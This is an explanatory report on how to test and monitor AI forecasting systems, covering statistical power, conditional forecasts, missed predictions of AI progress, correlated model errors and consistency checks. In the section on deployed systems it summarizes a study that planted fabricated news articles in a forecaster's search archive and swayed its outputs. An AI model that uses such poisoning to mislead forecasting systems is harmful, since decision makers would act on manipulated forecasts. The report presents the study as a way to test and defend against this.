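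Metaculus measured a gap of 1.25 points between bots and Pros in spring 2026, on the log-based scale of its Pro contest. The interval around that gap implies an SD of about 18 points across questions, down from about 42 in the second quarter of 2025, when the bots and the Pros disagreed more. Confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 seasons of 99 questions each, and by then the bots would be completely different. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that bare models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so 1.25 points is probably only a month or two of progress, and a buyer shouldn't wait for a test precise enough to confirm it.

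Costs vary more than Brier scores do. In the delivery example, the AI and the rule of thumb disagreed about 260 deliveries, 40 of which were late. The average saving was $167 per delivery, with a standard deviation of about $3,400, so the company would need about 3,250 deliveries, or eight months, to confirm the saving. It could reasonably start using the AI after three months and keep measuring the saving, since the AI is cheap and the rule of thumb is still available.

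All of these figures assume that the questions are independent. Linked questions provide less evidence, so the test needs more of them. If questions come in groups of m and the score differences within a group have a correlation of c, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)c. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, which raises the requirement from 441 questions to 970. The manufacturer should also count how many separate causes of delay its test covered, because a single port strike could delay 50 deliveries at once.

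### Questions that begin with "if"

Many decisions depend on conditional questions, such as how likely an accident is if a city closes a bridge. According to Alexander, the AI systems that did worse on these questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's test seemed to misunderstand the concept. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement, and the institute expects to have a better measure in a few months. Until then, a good score on ordinary questions is weak evidence about conditional ones.

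Conditional forecasts are also harder to test, because a tester can score one only if its condition comes true. If one condition in five does, a tester has to ask about 2,200 questions to get 441 that can be scored. Some errors are never discovered. Suppose an AI puts the chance of a serious accident at 10% if a bridge stays open and 1% if it closes, and the city closes it. If the 10% should have been 1%, closing the bridge did not reduce the risk, but the city can't learn this from the outcome because the bridge did not stay open.

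Forecasts can also change what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a case in which no forecast can be correct. For example, a forecast of a shortage may prompt extra orders that prevent it, while a forecast of no shortage lets it happen. A conditional forecast can avoid the problem by giving one probability of a shortage if extra orders are placed and another if they are not. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the orders and nothing else influences both the orders and the outcome.

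Even correct conditional forecasts can mislead a decision maker about cause and effect. In Alexander's example, an election result has no effect on the economy, but a recession affects both. There is a 50% chance that a recession is on the way. In a recession, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning and the economy has a 70% chance of being weak a year later. Without one, the chances are 40% and 20%. A forecaster with a perfect record on conditional questions would then give a 53% chance of a weak economy if the opposition wins and 33% if it loses. A voter might take the difference of about 20 points as a reason to vote against the opposition.

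The remedy is to ask separately about the two cases, recession and no recession. The forecasts would then be the same whoever wins. Ten such yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, according to Alexander, but no study has measured how well it works.

Testing causal forecasts in the real world is nearly impossible, since nobody can rerun an election. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing them in Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to budgets or wars, but the experiment could show how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary questions to causal ones.

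### Forecasts of AI progress

Top human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. On September 8, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved one. The agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains.

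One such miss proves little, because events that a good forecaster puts at 5% should happen one time in 20. But other forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares recent forecasts with results, including his own for a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people forecast. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most.

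Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. It did, and several of these misses came from the same mistaken assumption that it would not.

Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later revised to 75%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with internal data from AI companies on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. So people may have underestimated benchmark scores while overestimating how much real work AI with those scores could do.

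A forecast also depends on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. The question requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the forecasters may have allowed time for publication as well as for AI to find a proof.

A government that wants to use an AI forecaster for AI policy should test it on questions about AI, and score questions about benchmarks, real work and politics separately. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who forecast AI capabilities well by extending trend lines have a much worse record on politics, which now has more influence on how AI develops.

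### Once the system is in use

Results from before deployment go out of date. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* warns that past competence doesn't guarantee future reliability, since the quality of the sources may change and the test data may not match the conditions of use. The supplier may also replace the underlying model, in which case the user should run the old and new versions side by side on the same questions if the old one is still available.

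A simple monthly check is to add up the forecasts and compare the total with the number of events. If 200 forecasts average 20%, about 40 events should happen, with a standard deviation of at most 6. If 55 happen, the forecasts are probably too low. This check won't show whether the system has become worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which takes far more data to detect.

Acting on forecasts can also distort the record used to score them. Suppose the owner of the 100 machines follows forecaster A and repairs the 50 that A put at 30%. None of those breaks down, but five of the others do. The correlation between forecasts and breakdowns, which would have been 0.25 without repairs, is now −0.23, only because the repairs prevented breakdowns. To keep a usable record, the owner could leave a few randomly chosen machines unrepaired, if a breakdown is cheap enough. The manufacturer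 doesn't have this problem, because ordering a backup doesn't affect whether a delivery is late.

Shared errors don't show up in any one user's results. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The errors (forecast minus outcome) of each pair of models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 Spiro cites for pairs of people. Part of the 0.77 is luck, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The human crowd's Brier score of 0.084 is a rough upper limit on the variance that comes from luck. That is about half the variance of the models' errors, so luck alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 at most. The rest of the correlation seems to be due to mistakes the models share.

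Averaging models helps less when their errors are similar. If the errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models lowers the variance of the error by 15%, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2. Shared errors are more dangerous when many organizations rely on the same few models. If every bank underestimates the same risk, they will all be unprepared at once, even if each bank's AI beat its old method in testing.

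Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters were adopting the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch. On 179 questions open at the time, the crowd's forecasts moved toward the models', but Spiro could explain this by both moving toward the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it doesn't rule out such an influence. To check its own systems, an organization could subtract the crowd's forecast or market price from each system's forecasts, which removes most of the luck, and then correlate what remains.

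AI forecasters that read the news can also be misled by false stories. Lu and Zhang added fabricated articles to the archive that their small models searched. One article per question pushed 56% of the forecasts they targeted to the other side of 50%. Five articles worsened the Brier score of the best search-based setup from 0.184 to 0.372. Labeling a story as coming from a major news agency did not change how much weight the models gave it. Larger models may be harder to mislead, but buyers should test this. One way is to remove each source in turn and see how far the forecast moves. If one story accounts for most of a forecast, a person should check the story before anyone acts on the forecast.

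Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that forecasting is often valuable in itself because it brings experts and decision makers together to think through what might happen. An organization that relies on an AI forecaster may lose this benefit, which no score measures. The benefit matters more for a cabinet planning for a war than for a company ordering spare parts.

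### Routine decisions and rare disasters

| Measure | Thousands of small decisions a year | Rare, costly events |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the user's threshold | Should decide the matter within months | The right measure, but there are too few events to settle it |
| Brier score | Useful for explaining a result | Barely affected by the mistakes that matter |
| Log score | Useful for explaining a result | Better than Brier, but sensitive to wrongly settled questions |
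| Calibration | The user's own results are enough for a correction | Needs many forecasts, most of them near zero |
| Correlation or AUC | Early screening, or a fixed budget | Early screening only, and imprecise |
| Consistency of the forecasts | Optional | Can be checked before any outcome is known |

For the supervisor of 1,000 banks, following Ines cost 300 and following Omar cost 610. If Omar's five high-risk banks were among Ines's 100, following Ines instead of Omar saved an average of 0.31 per bank, with an SD of about 7. Confirming that Ines is better would take about 3,900 bank-years, or four years of watching all the banks, even though following her halves the cost. The manufacturer needed a similar number of deliveries but could collect them in eight months.

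While waiting for outcomes, the supervisor can test whether the forecasts contradict one another. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent can be led to accept one. Suppose an AI puts the chance that bank A fails at 10% and the chance that banks A and B both fail at 12%. Using contracts that pay $1, somebody could sell the AI one on both failures for 12 cents, buy one on A's failure from it for 10 cents, and make at least 2 cents in every case. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies such tests to forecasts of stock returns several years ahead, which nobody can score yet. The tests can only rule a system out, since a forecaster who gives every bank a 1% chance of failing can be consistent and still know nothing about any of them.

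The supervisor can also test the AI on more common events of the same type, such as credit downgrades or emergency loans, though skill at predicting those may not carry over fully to predicting failures.

When none of this settles how good the forecasts are, it helps to work out how wrong one would have to be to change the decision. In the flood example, the precaution is worth taking if the chance of a flood is above 2%. If the AI forecasts 10%, taking the precaution is right unless the true chance is below 2%, a fifth of the forecast. If the AI forecasts 1%, doing nothing is right only if the true chance is less than double the forecast. Few AI forecasters have a good enough record on rare events to justify relying on the 1%, so the government should get a second opinion before deciding to do nothing.
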